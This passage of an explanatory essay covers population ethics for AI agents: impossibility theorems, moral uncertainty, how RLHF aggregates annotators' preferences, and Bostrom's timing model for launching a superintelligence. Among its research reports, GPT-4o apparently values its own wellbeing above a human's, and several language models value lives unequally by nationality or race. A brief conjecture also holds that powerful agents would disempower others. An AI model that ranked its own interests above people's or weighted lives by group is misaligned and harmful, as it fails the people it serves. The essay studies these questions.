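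Eckersley argues that the theorem also applies to an agent that learns its values from people, at every stage of training, if what it learns is a complete ranking. The people who supervise the agent may also give cyclic answers. Suppose that 90% of them prefer population B to A, 90% prefer C to B, 90% prefer D to C and 90% prefer A to D. If the agent assumes that each percentage depends only on the difference between two populations' scores, the best fit gives all four the same score. The agent would then be indifferent between populations about which people have strong preferences.

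This reply seems right, and it applies to Hibbard's design, which turns people's learned ratings into a single number. It is less clear that the theorem counts against complete rankings. Every complete ranking conflicts with at least one of the theorem's four intuitions, but one of those intuitions may be mistaken, as Huemer argues of the one about quality. Eckersley's stronger point is that people disagree, but they also disagree about γ and about how much extra weight the worse off should get, and an agent has to act on some answer to those questions.

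### Rankings with gaps

One of Eckersley's alternatives is a partial ranking, which can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. This removes the contradiction only if at least two of the four pairs in the cycle from A to B to C to D and back to A are unranked.

Suppose the ranking leaves open only the comparison between D and A. Then B is at least as good as A, C is at least as good as B, and D is at least as good as C. So D is at least as good as A, which means the ranking does compare them. The same reasoning works for any other single gap, because the remaining three comparisons link the two outcomes left uncompared.

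The critical-range rule, which requires a higher score at every c from 0 to 5, leaves exactly two gaps. The scores are in billions.

| Population | Score at c = 0 | Score at c = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 750 |
| B | 1,610 | −2,440 |
| C | 1,620 | −2,430 |
| D | 2,430 | −1,620 |

C beats B and D beats C in both columns. But A loses to B and D in the first column and beats them in the second, so the rule doesn't rank A against either. Eckersley would count two conditions as uncertain here. As worded above, though, dominance addition requires only that B isn't worse than A, which is true if the two are unranked. The rule therefore meets three of the four conditions and fails only the quality condition. Sakamoto notes that a similar impossibility theorem holds for incomplete rankings. But a partial ranking can avoid ranking any of these pairs the wrong way round.

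An agent could instead assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Each ranking gets at least one of the four comparisons wrong according to the conditions, so the four probabilities of error add up to at least 100%, and at least one must be 25% or more. For example, an agent that gives the total rule a probability of 60% and the average rule 40% has a 60% chance of violating the quality condition and a 40% chance of violating the dominance addition condition. With a circle of n comparisons, at least one probability of error must be 1/n or more.

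Either kind of agent still has to act. Eckersley suggests several possible responses for an agent that can't rank its options, including doing nothing, asking people, choosing at random and treating the options as equally good, but considers none of them ideal. Doing nothing also has consequences, which the agent may be unable to rank against those of its other options. Treating unranked options as equally good can lead the agent to a clearly worse plan. Suppose it is planning A and switches to D, which the critical-range rule allows because the two are unranked. It may then switch from D to a population of 10 billion people at 79 for the same reason, ending up with A's population at a lower level of welfare. To prevent this, the agent would have to remember the plans it gave up and refuse anything worse than one of them.

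Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. Neither conjecture has a proof. The second seems doubtful for an agent that handles its uncertainty by maximising an average of the rival objectives, because that average itself gives a complete ranking.

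### Acting on several rules at once

Sometimes the agent may not need to know which rule is right. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* considers the possibility that all the rules agree on a particular climate policy. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, note that even the average rule may favour humanity's survival, since living standards have risen over the centuries and further generations would raise the all-time average. But the rules disagree on whether an agent should create A or D.

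Greaves and Ord study maximising expected moral value. The agent multiplies each rule's score for an option by the probability that the rule is right, then adds up the results. In their example, the options are 4 people with welfare 50 each or 16 people with welfare 25 each. The larger group scores 200 higher under the total rule and 25 lower under the average rule. If the two rules are equally likely, the larger group's expected moral value is higher by 100 − 12.5 = 87.5.

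Now suppose the average rule has a 99% probability and the total rule 1%, and multiply both groups by the same number.

| Options | Average rule's contribution | Total rule's contribution | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 at 50, or 16 at 25 | −24.75 | +2 | Smaller group |
| 52 at 50, or 208 at 25 | −24.75 | +26 | Larger group |
| 4 billion at 50, or 16 billion at 25 | −24.75 | +2 billion | Larger group |

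As the groups grow, one option's lead under the average rule stays the same size, while the other option's lead under the total rule keeps growing. The two rules have no common unit, so we could make each point on the average rule's scale count a million times as much. But this would only delay the switch to the option with the higher total until the groups have about 50 million and 198 million people.

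Greaves and Ord show that the total rule also comes to dominate variable-value rules and two person-affecting views when enough people are at stake. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion new people each century, and the present generation can reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare. If a present person's gain counts equally under both rules, the total rule favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a rule that counts only present people opposes it. A probability of just over 1% for the total rule is then enough to make the sacrifice the better choice.

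Critical-level rules can still influence the agent's choices alongside the total rule as the population grows, because the negative value they give to lives below the critical level grows too. If an agent assigns a probability of 40% to the total rule and 10% to a rule with a critical level of 5, the two together act like a single rule with a critical level of 1.

Greaves and Ord suggest that a rule with only a 1% probability of being correct can reasonably have this much influence, just as a small risk of fire makes home insurance sensible. They are less comfortable that, however small the probability of the total rule, a large enough population with lives barely above the combined critical level will outrank any population with excellent lives. They liken this to handing your wallet to a mugger who promises unlimited benefits, because there is a tiny chance he is telling the truth.

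Designers can prevent the total rule from dominating by rescaling the rules, just as equal range and equal variance rescale people's utilities. If they apply equal range separately to each choice between two options, both rules have the same amount at stake, so the more probable rule always determines the choice.

Rescaling each rule's scores once for all possible worlds makes the result depend on which worlds are included. With up to a trillion people at welfare levels from 0 to 100, the total rule's scores run from 0 to 100 trillion and the average rule's from 0 to 100. The difference between 4 billion people at 50 and 16 billion at 25 is then a quarter of the average rule's range but only 0.2% of the total rule's, so the total rule determines the choice only if its probability is above 99%. If the largest possible population is 16 billion, that threshold falls to two thirds. *Moral Uncertainty*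 (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) devotes a chapter to "variance voting", which equalizes the rules' variance instead of their range and has the same problem.

Another approach is to imagine a parliament in which each rule has seats in proportion to its probability. If the delegates vote, a rule with 60% of the seats wins every time. If they bargain, delegates for the average rule might accept some population growth in return for a ban on creating people at welfare 1. Delegates can then prioritize what matters most under their own rule, without needing a common unit to compare the rules. Eckersley objects that a parliament still contains a version of the exchange-rate problem and doesn't escape the theorems. This is true of any parliament that produces a complete ranking, but bargaining might still be fairer than letting one rule win everything.

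Following the most probable rule is cruder. If that rule has a probability of only 10%, the agent might choose an option that is 90% likely to be much worse than another. The choice also depends on how finely we divide the rules. If a total rule has a probability of 40% and an average rule 30%, the agent follows the total rule. But if we divide the total rule into four equally likely versions with different curves f, each has only 10%, and the agent follows the average rule instead.

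The agent could also defer to people. Eckersley suggests that it act alone only when the option most likely to be best leads the next by a set margin in probability. If the margin were 30 percentage points, an agent that gave one option a 60% chance of being best and the other 40% would ask people to decide. This leaves the decision with people who can be held accountable for it, but their preferences may form the same cycle, and then the order of the questions could determine the outcome. The agent also can't consult the people it might create.

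Postponing choices that are hard to reverse can also help. Suppose there are two equally likely rules that share a scale, and two permanent plans. Each plan scores 10 under a different rule and 0 under the other. Choosing now has an expected score of 5. If waiting lowers the score by 1 point but reveals the right rule, the expected score is 9. But waiting is a pure loss if research never settles the question, which the theorems make a real possibility. Waiting also isn't neutral between the rules. Creating a trillion people is irreversible, as extinction is, because the agent couldn't undo it without killing them.

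### Experiments on people's judgements

If an agent is to defer to people, their views about populations matter. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with 5,776 participants, all recruited in the United States. In one, 461 people compared civilisations whose happiness was given on a scale from −100 (extreme suffering) to 100 (extreme happiness). The researchers told some to answer quickly and others to think hard. The table shows the average answers about happy civilisations, where 1 means definitely choosing the smaller one, 4 means they are equally good and 7 means definitely choosing the larger one.

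| 1,000 people at 100, or… | Quick answers | Considered answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

People seemed to care about both total and average welfare. They accepted a small fall in average welfare if it meant many more people, but their average answer did not rank even a billion people at a welfare level of 50 above a thousand at 100. Thinking harder moved their answers towards the total rule.

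In another experiment, with 482 people, participants' preferences resembled the Sadistic Conclusion. They tended to prefer a population of 1,000 people at −100 and another 1,000 at −90 to one with only the 1,000 at −100. Yet when asked in general terms, participants said it was bad to add unhappy people who are less unhappy than the average.

Participants also tended to give suffering more weight than happiness. In one study they said, on average, that about 75% of a population had to be extremely happy, and the rest extremely unhappy, for its existence to be better than its non-existence. When the researchers described mild happiness and unhappiness as exactly equal in intensity, the average fell to about 62%, and the most common answer was 51%. But participants judged that adding one very happy person was about as good as adding one very unhappy person was bad. Few people seem to hold the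 strict asymmetry. In an earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, described by Caviola and colleagues, only 15% thought a possible child's suffering was morally relevant to a couple's decision but the child's happiness wasn't.

The wording of the question strongly affects people's answers. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports that people wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would push a button to create a world, but only about three when they judged whether a world was worth having. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, praises the hypothesis tests but finds that framing effects remain and that some results seem contradictory. Some participants also misunderstand the questions. In the study in the table, the researchers excluded about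 a quarter of those recruited for failing a question about what zero meant. In another study, only 47% recognised that 4,000 people at 60 and 6,000 at 40 have the same total.

*Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics* (Allanson and Robson, 2024) estimates people's preferences from the allocations they make in three experimental treatments. Designers can use such estimates to identify which rule best fits people's choices, but not to determine whether those choices are right.

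Surveys can't settle which of the four conditions is false, particularly when the same people give conflicting answers, but they can test claims about common sense. The finding that people think it good to add a happy person counts against the claim that most people are neutral about making happy people. It doesn't show that they think anyone has a duty to have children, because the researchers asked which world was better, not what anyone ought to do. A reward-maximising agent treats those as the same question, so it could turn a mild preference for a world with more happy people into a reason to create as many people as it can.

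## How present AI systems aggregate preferences and discount time

Developers of language models already turn many people's judgements into one reward, though most treat this as a statistical problem rather than a choice of aggregation rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

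The usual way to fit the scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that if two answers have rewards r and r′, an annotator prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(r′−r)). An answer whose reward is one point higher than the other's has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a three-point difference raises the chance to 95%. Each answer has a single reward, so the model treats disagreement between annotators as random error around a shared opinion.

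### Comparisons hide how much people care

Suppose 100 people compare three answers to a question about taking a painkiller with alcohol. One is brief, one is chatty, and one is careful and includes a warning that matters greatly to twenty people with liver disease. The first three rows give the welfare each person gets from each answer.

| | Brief | Chatty | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 people who like short answers | 7 | 6 | 5 |
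| 35 people who like conversation | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 20 people with liver disease | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Total welfare | 545 | 515 | 600 |
| Share of comparisons won | 72.5% | 57.5% | 20% |
| Bradley–Terry reward | 1.63 | 1.17 | 0 |

The careful answer produces the most welfare and gets the lowest reward, because 80 of the 100 people slightly prefer either of the others.

An answer's share of comparisons won is its Borda score, named after an 18th-century voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out a proof that Bradley–Terry rewards always rank answers by Borda score if there are unlimited data and each answer can have its own reward. The best-fitting rewards make each answer's average predicted win rate equal its actual one. Here the rewards predict that the brief answer beats the careful one 84% of the time and the chatty one 61% of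 the time. The true figures are 80% and 65%, but both pairs average 72.5%. Since an answer with a higher reward always has a higher predicted average, ranking by reward gives the same order as ranking by Borda score.

Training can then magnify the gap. The standard formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. If the language model starts out giving the three answers equally often, the careful answer's share falls from a third to 11% at β = 1, and to about 1 in 4,000 at β = 5.

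The people with liver disease cannot show how much they care. If the careful answer were worth 3 to them instead of 10, they would make the same choices, but its total would be 460, the lowest of the three. The same data therefore fit a population for which the careful answer is best and one for which it is worst.

The consistency of people's choices reflects how much they care, but only up to a point. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows this with two groups. Suppose 70% of people gain 1 unit of welfare from a new answer and 30% lose 100. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, someone who gains 1 unit picks the new answer 73% of the time. The new answer therefore wins at least 0.7 × 73% = 51% of comparisons, even if everyone in the minority rejects it, so it gets the higher reward although it lowers average welfare by 29.3 units. It would still get the higher reward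 if each person in the minority lost a million units, because nobody can reject an answer more than 100% of the time.

### What more data could recover

Halpern and colleagues describe how much welfare such methods can lose in the worst case. They scale each person's welfare to lie between 0 and 1 and use η to measure how reliably people choose the answer that is better for them. At η = 10, someone whose welfare would be 0.1 higher with the better answer picks it 73% of the time. For large η, the best achievable total welfare can be at least about η times the total from Bradley–Terry reward learning with unrestrained training. No method that uses a single comparison from each person can guarantee a factor below about η/2.

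An alternative called Nash learning reaches that limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. Its guarantee is better, but in the painkiller example it would still always give the brief answer, which beats each of the others by a majority. That loses only 9% of the achievable total, far less than in the worst case, but the loss falls entirely on the people with liver disease.

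Asking each person more than one question can help more than changing the aggregation formula. If two answers each win half of all comparisons, everyone may be indifferent, or half the population may strongly prefer one answer and half the other. One comparison per person can't distinguish these cases. If we ask each person the same question twice, indifferent people will repeat their answer only half the time, while people with strong preferences nearly always will. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types of people, and so to optimise whichever aggregation rule the designers choose. The time people take to answer also gives some information about how strong their preferences are.

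Aouad and colleagues keep the single comparison but assume that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Under that assumption, the answer that most people prefer also has the higher average utility, so their "sign estimator" fits only the direction of the majority's preference, not its size. In simulations with artificial personas calibrated to real users, it reduced disagreement with the population's true average preferences from 12% to 8%. It would still rank the careful answer lower, because twenty people with a great deal at stake make the distribution asymmetric.

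Reward models must also score answers that nobody has compared. They do this by scoring features that answers share, which limits the rankings they can produce. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three answers whose only feature has the values 0, 1 and 2. A reward that is a straight-line function of this feature can rank the answers in increasing or decreasing order but can never put the middle one first. If the feature is length and everyone likes the medium answer best, the reward goes against a unanimous preference. Real reward models use many more features, but earlier work found that richer classes of reward can fail in the same way. The paper's method reduced violations of unanimous and majority preferences by 16% on a real dataset, compared with a standard linear fit.

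### Choosing a welfare objective first

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose that designers choose a welfare objective and then work out which model achieves it. They estimate each person's preferences separately, as weights on features of the options, such as how many years of life a kidney patient would gain. A model's "impact" is how much of each feature its choices deliver on average, compared with choosing at random. Multiplying the impact on each feature by a person's weight for it, then adding the results, gives that person's welfare. If a model delivers 0.3 of one feature and −0.1 of another, and Ana's weights on them are 2 and 1, her welfare is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

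Total welfare is then a linear function of the impact, so designers can maximise it with standard methods and add conditions, such as a minimum level for everyone. They justify using a weighted sum by citing Harsanyi's theorem.

The same mathematics implies that, under its assumptions, each person's expected welfare with current RLHF is the same as it would be with a model that answers each question by picking an annotator at random and copying that person's choice. Whoever recruits the annotators therefore sets the weights, even if nobody writes them down.

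If annotators always choose the option they prefer, and each is equally likely to label any question, labelling becomes a "random dictatorship" in which everyone has an equal chance of deciding. Its advantage is that nobody gains by exaggerating. Wojtowicz and colleagues used real choices in four domains to calculate how far welfare under this method falls below the highest achievable total. The shortfall was 16% in kidney allocation, 26% in chatbot answers, 31% in food donation and 42% in trolley problems. It was larger where majorities were narrower.

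Both RLHF and the rule that maximised total welfare left some of the 2,387 annotators in the chatbot data worse off than if the model had chosen at random. Setting a minimum welfare level prevented this by giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. This lowered average welfare, mainly because accommodating a small number of people's preferences made everyone else much worse off.

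This approach at least makes the aggregation rule visible. But its welfare figures depend on how consistently people choose, because the method treats consistent choices as strong preferences. If Ana and Ben have the same amount at stake but Ben answers carelessly, Ben counts for less. This is another way of putting people on a common scale, and it needs justification as much as equal range or equal variance does. The annotators also judged options that affected other people, such as patients waiting for a kidney, so "welfare" here often means how closely a model's decisions match someone's opinions.

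### Exchange rates between lives

A reward built from comparisons of answers doesn't determine how a model will compare lives when asked. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured this by giving language models pairs of outcomes and asking, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They asked each question in both orders and fitted a utility to every outcome, so that a larger gap between two utilities meant a more one-sided choice.

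To compare lives, they used outcomes with different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

The utility of N lives in a country can be modelled as a ln N + b, where a and b are constants fitted for each country. Suppose a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has about the same utility as ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. Mazeika and colleagues found a ratio of roughly this size for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. They also found that the model valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

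The curve matters as much as the ratio. An agent that adds up welfare counts the hundredth life as much as the first. On a logarithmic curve, however, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much as going from 1 to 10. An agent that maximised this utility would be indifferent between saving ten people for certain and flipping a coin to save either one or a hundred. Adding up individuals' welfare with equal stakes and fixed weights cannot produce this indifference.

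Critics objected that the question doesn't state that the people in the other option will die. A model might prefer the news that one Japanese person has recovered to the news that ten Americans have, without being willing to sacrifice the ten. One critic reworded the question so that only one of the outcomes could happen, and found much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions in GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. The researchers replied that the new wording described different states of the world. They agreed that the models have no single utility function, and added that letting a model reason before it answers brings the exchange rates much closer to 1.

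Newer models still gave unequal answers to questions of the original kind. *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, a forum post that reproduces tests by the blogger Arctotherium, covers models from late 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving white people from terminal illness one-eighth as much as saving black people. GPT-5 treated most racial groups almost equally but valued white people's lives one-twentieth as much as the others. Only Grok 4 Fast was roughly egalitarian. The method was similar, so the objection about wording applies to these figures too.

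The strongest evidence against a fixed exchange rate comes from *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models could reason before choosing between outcomes, and some prompts set the choice within a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed from task to task, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the exact trade-offs did. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across tasks was 2.47 times the smallest. For human life against money, the ratio was about 1.9. In the school essay, for six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there. It did so for no region in a news article or Reddit post, or when given no task.

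Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate as the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, with "no change" set at zero, so we can't compare their figures directly with GPT-4o's ten to one. But their figures do suggest that such a number depends on the task as well as the model. It may vary even within the same task. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer to a trolley problem 30% of the time and, nine days later with the same prompt, 14% of the time.

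Models' answers to questions about moral principles don't match a simple sum of welfare either. Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, tested fifteen models from the GPT-4 generation and earlier. Most models' answers strongly supported impartial concern for everyone's welfare, though larger models' answers were closer to the human average. Most also opposed harming some people to help a greater number, more firmly than people do. An agent that maximised total welfare would accept such harm whenever it raised the total.

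### $1,000 now or more later

The standard RLHF objective contains no discount factor. It scores each answer as a whole, so an answer's effects on someone's life ten years later count only to the extent that annotators consider them. Researchers have therefore looked for discounting in models' choices.

Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum at which a model was equally likely to choose either option. If that sum is $2,000 for a delay of ten months, money ten months away has a weight of one half. They then compared the exponential curve that a constant γ produces with a hyperbolic curve, in which the weight after n months is 1/(1 + kn). A larger k means more impatience.

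Suppose both curves give a weight of one half at ten months, so that k is 0.1 for the hyperbolic curve. At 60 months the exponential weight is 1.6% and the hyperbolic weight is 14%. Hyperbolic discounting also produces preference reversals like those of a group whose members differ in patience. For example, $1,000 now is worth more than $1,200 in three months, which is discounted to $923. If both payments are delayed by a year, they are worth $455 and $480, so the later payment is worth more.

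GPT-4o's choices fitted the hyperbolic curve closely and the exponential one poorly, and the hyperbolic fit improved in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues excluded from their main analysis any model whose choices gave no consistent curve. They concluded that the larger models place considerable weight on the future, but a hyperbolic shape alone doesn't establish that, because a hyperbolic discounter with k = 10 gives money a year away less than 1% of its present weight. The choices were also about money, and a discount rate for money, like economists' rates for goods, can't serve as the γ in a welfare reward.

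Later studies give little reason to think that models share a stable discount curve. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested choices between smaller sums sooner and larger sums later. Someone who discounts consistently waits more often as the extra payment grows and less often as the delay grows. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, did not follow this pattern. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) notes that functions designed for human impatience may not suit AI, and that researchers need to check whether a fitted curve is stable across contexts.

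Where the answers look human, models may be copying descriptions of humans. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which someone asked a model how it had arrived at its answers about money. The model replied that it had no use for money and had estimated a discount rate common in experiments on people, who research shows discount hyperbolically. A model's explanation of its own output may be wrong, but this one is plausible because the questions closely resemble those in well-known experiments.

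### Answers are not rewards

None of these measurements reveals a reward that governs a model's behavior. The RLHF reward changes a model during training, but the finished model doesn't need to calculate it to answer a question. The fitted utilities are researchers' summaries of hypothetical choices. Even if every annotator had equal weight in training, the model's answers could still value Japanese and American lives unequally, because the annotators were comparing texts, not patients.

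Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the fitted utilities predict anything beyond forced choices. They asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows some consistency between two kinds of question, but naming a painting has no consequences for the model. A better test would give an agent a budget to spend on several groups of people over several years and infer its weights and discount factor from what it bought.

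Designers could read those numbers in the formula for an agent like Hibbard's, although they would still have to check that the agent follows it. They can only estimate the numbers for a language model from its behaviour, and estimates from one task may not hold for another.

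## One decision computed: when to launch a superintelligence

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) combines these choices in a single formula, which makes it easier to see how they interact. The formula ranks dates for launching a superintelligence that might kill everyone or might greatly extend people's lives. The ranking is for an imagined planner and isn't a reward for the superintelligence to maximise, but the planner has to settle much the same questions as the designer of a reward, including how to discount welfare and whose welfare to count. Bostrom counts only people alive today, much like Hibbard's fixed list.

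### From a 97% risk to a launch date

People alive today can expect to live about 40 more years on average. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence would develop medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

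(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, it would be 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching, but the planner could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying at a yearly rate of m₀ = 1/40. After a successful launch the death rate is m₁ = 1/1,400. Life expectancy is then highest if the planner launches when the risk has fallen to

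(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s)

Here s is the rate of safety progress, about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year. The formula then gives a risk of 18.6%. At that level, another year of waiting would cut the risk by about 2 percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during the year, and about four fifths of them would have survived a launch. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes 9.4 years to fall to 18.6%. Waiting until then gives people alive today an expected 910 more years of life, compared with 700 for an immediate launch, although about a fifth of them die before the launch.

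Slower progress in reducing the risk can mean a shorter wait. With the same starting risk, the best delay is 1.7 years if the risk falls by 90% a year, because the work is soon done. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the planner should launch at once, because too many people would die waiting for small improvements.

### Discounting, better lives and diminishing value

The next table adds further assumptions one at a time, and each row keeps those above it. The delays are Bostrom's, and the other figures are his or follow from his formulas. The last three columns assume a starting risk of 50%.

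| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Delay if risk falls 10% a year | Risk at that launch | Delay if risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life only | 97% | 9.4 years | 18.6% | None |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years | 15.1% | 29.1 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | 24.7% | None |
| Extra years worth less and less | 61% | 8.4 years | 20.6% | 4.4 years |

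The discount rate is pure time preference, which is hard to justify for welfare, but it more than halves the highest acceptable risk in the second column. At a 3% rate, an expected 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years that people can expect anyway are worth about 18.

Whether discounting delays the launch or brings it forward depends on how good life would be afterwards. These are the best delays when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year:

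| Yearly discount rate | Same quality of life | Doubled quality of life |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

Waiting another year gives people a year of ordinary life now but postpones the long life after a launch. That year is worth only 1/1,400 of the long life without discounting, but about 3% of it at a 3% discount rate. At that rate, postponing the long life by a year also makes it worth 3% less, but this loss matters only if the launch would have succeeded. Discounting therefore adds slightly more to the benefit of waiting than to the loss from waiting.

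If life after the launch is twice as good, the year of ordinary life is worth only about 1.5% of what follows. Postponing the launch still reduces the value of what follows by 3%, so discounting favours an earlier launch if success is more likely than failure. When the risk falls by just 1% a year, the planner launches while failure is still more likely than success, so discounting delays the launch even if life afterwards is twice as good. If the risk starts at 80%, the best wait grows from 21.9 years at a 1.5% discount rate to 31.4 years at 5%.

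The last row of the first table assumes that ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. Bostrom raises each person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, a typical figure from studies of how people value longer lives. Doubling the total then makes it worth only 1.67 times as much. A planner who valued lives this way would refuse a coin flip that either doubled everyone's total or killed them all immediately.

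Safety work might also go faster once researchers can study the finished system. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months after the system is built, 25% a year for the next year and 5% a year for five years after that. Under the assumptions in the last row and with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which is when the fast progress ends. If the system would normally take ten years to build but could be built immediately, the planner should build it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on a burst of safety progress that he assumes and cannot yet measure.

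### The old, the young and the worse off

Using an average life expectancy of 40 years hides a conflict between people of different ages. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the undiscounted formula gives a best delay of about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and nearly 13 years for someone with 60 years left.

Bostrom argues that a prioritarian planner would launch earlier than one who adds up welfare, though he doesn't calculate a new date. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them can't wait for a safer one. If they are also worse off, giving their interests extra weight favors an earlier launch.

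But this depends on who counts as worse off. If the worse off are those who have lived fewer years so far, the young get priority, and they would rather wait. Bostrom rejects that measure with an example of two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. With only one dose available, he finds it implausible that the younger one has the stronger claim. He also rejects the view that people gain little from living past about 70, partly because old age would no longer bring illness and loneliness. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

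His argument gives priority according to how people would fare without a superintelligence. An ex post prioritarian rule, which applies its curve to how each life actually turns out, could favour a longer wait, so priority to the worse off doesn't clearly favour an early launch. Suppose the curve is the square root of total years lived, and a failed launch deprives a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old of 1,400 years each. The younger person's loss is √1,420 − √20 ≈ 33 and the older person's is √1,480 − √80 ≈ 30. By this measure the failed launch is somewhat worse for the young, who also have more time to wait for a safer one.

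### Counting everyone who could ever live

Bostrom counted all possible future people in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and reached a very different conclusion, that utilitarians should maximise the safety of technological development, not its speed. He argued that each year of delay loses a great deal of welfare, because advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe. But if the future could last a billion years and the risk of losing all of it is 50%, reducing that risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of nearly 20 million years.

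Now suppose the planner cares only about the vast future that follows a successful launch, and the only downside of waiting is a 0.1% yearly chance that something else destroys humanity first. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about 38 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch is just under 1%. By then, about 61% of the people alive today would have died.

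Even a modest concern for future generations greatly lengthens the delay before launch. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the delay grows from 8 months to 11 years. Their remaining life expectancy would be 1,008 years, compared with 1,120 under the selfish plan.

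### Growth against extinction

For Bostrom, the main benefit of a launch is longer and better lives. In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) weighs extinction risk against economic growth. His planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but brings a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

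Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and the extinction risk is 1% a year. The planner maximises the probability that humanity survives times the survivors' yearly welfare. In the table, c is consumption as a multiple of today's.

| Yearly welfare | Best time to run the AI | Total extinction risk | Final consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + ln c | 40 years | 33% | 55 times today's |
| 7 − 1/c | 4.5 years | 4% | 1.6 times today's |

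Both curves start at 6 and at first rise equally fast, but the second never exceeds 7. A planner who uses the second curve soon has little to gain from further growth, but everyone's lives are still at stake.

Summarising Jones's results, Bostrom notes that the acceptable risk rises sharply if the AI also reduces mortality. Someone who gains little from more consumption may still gain a lot from more years of life. If the AI doubled present people's life expectancy and left their yearly welfare unchanged, launching it would raise their expected total welfare at any extinction risk below 50%, whichever curve the planner used. That calculation again leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

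### Killing 97% of people for certain

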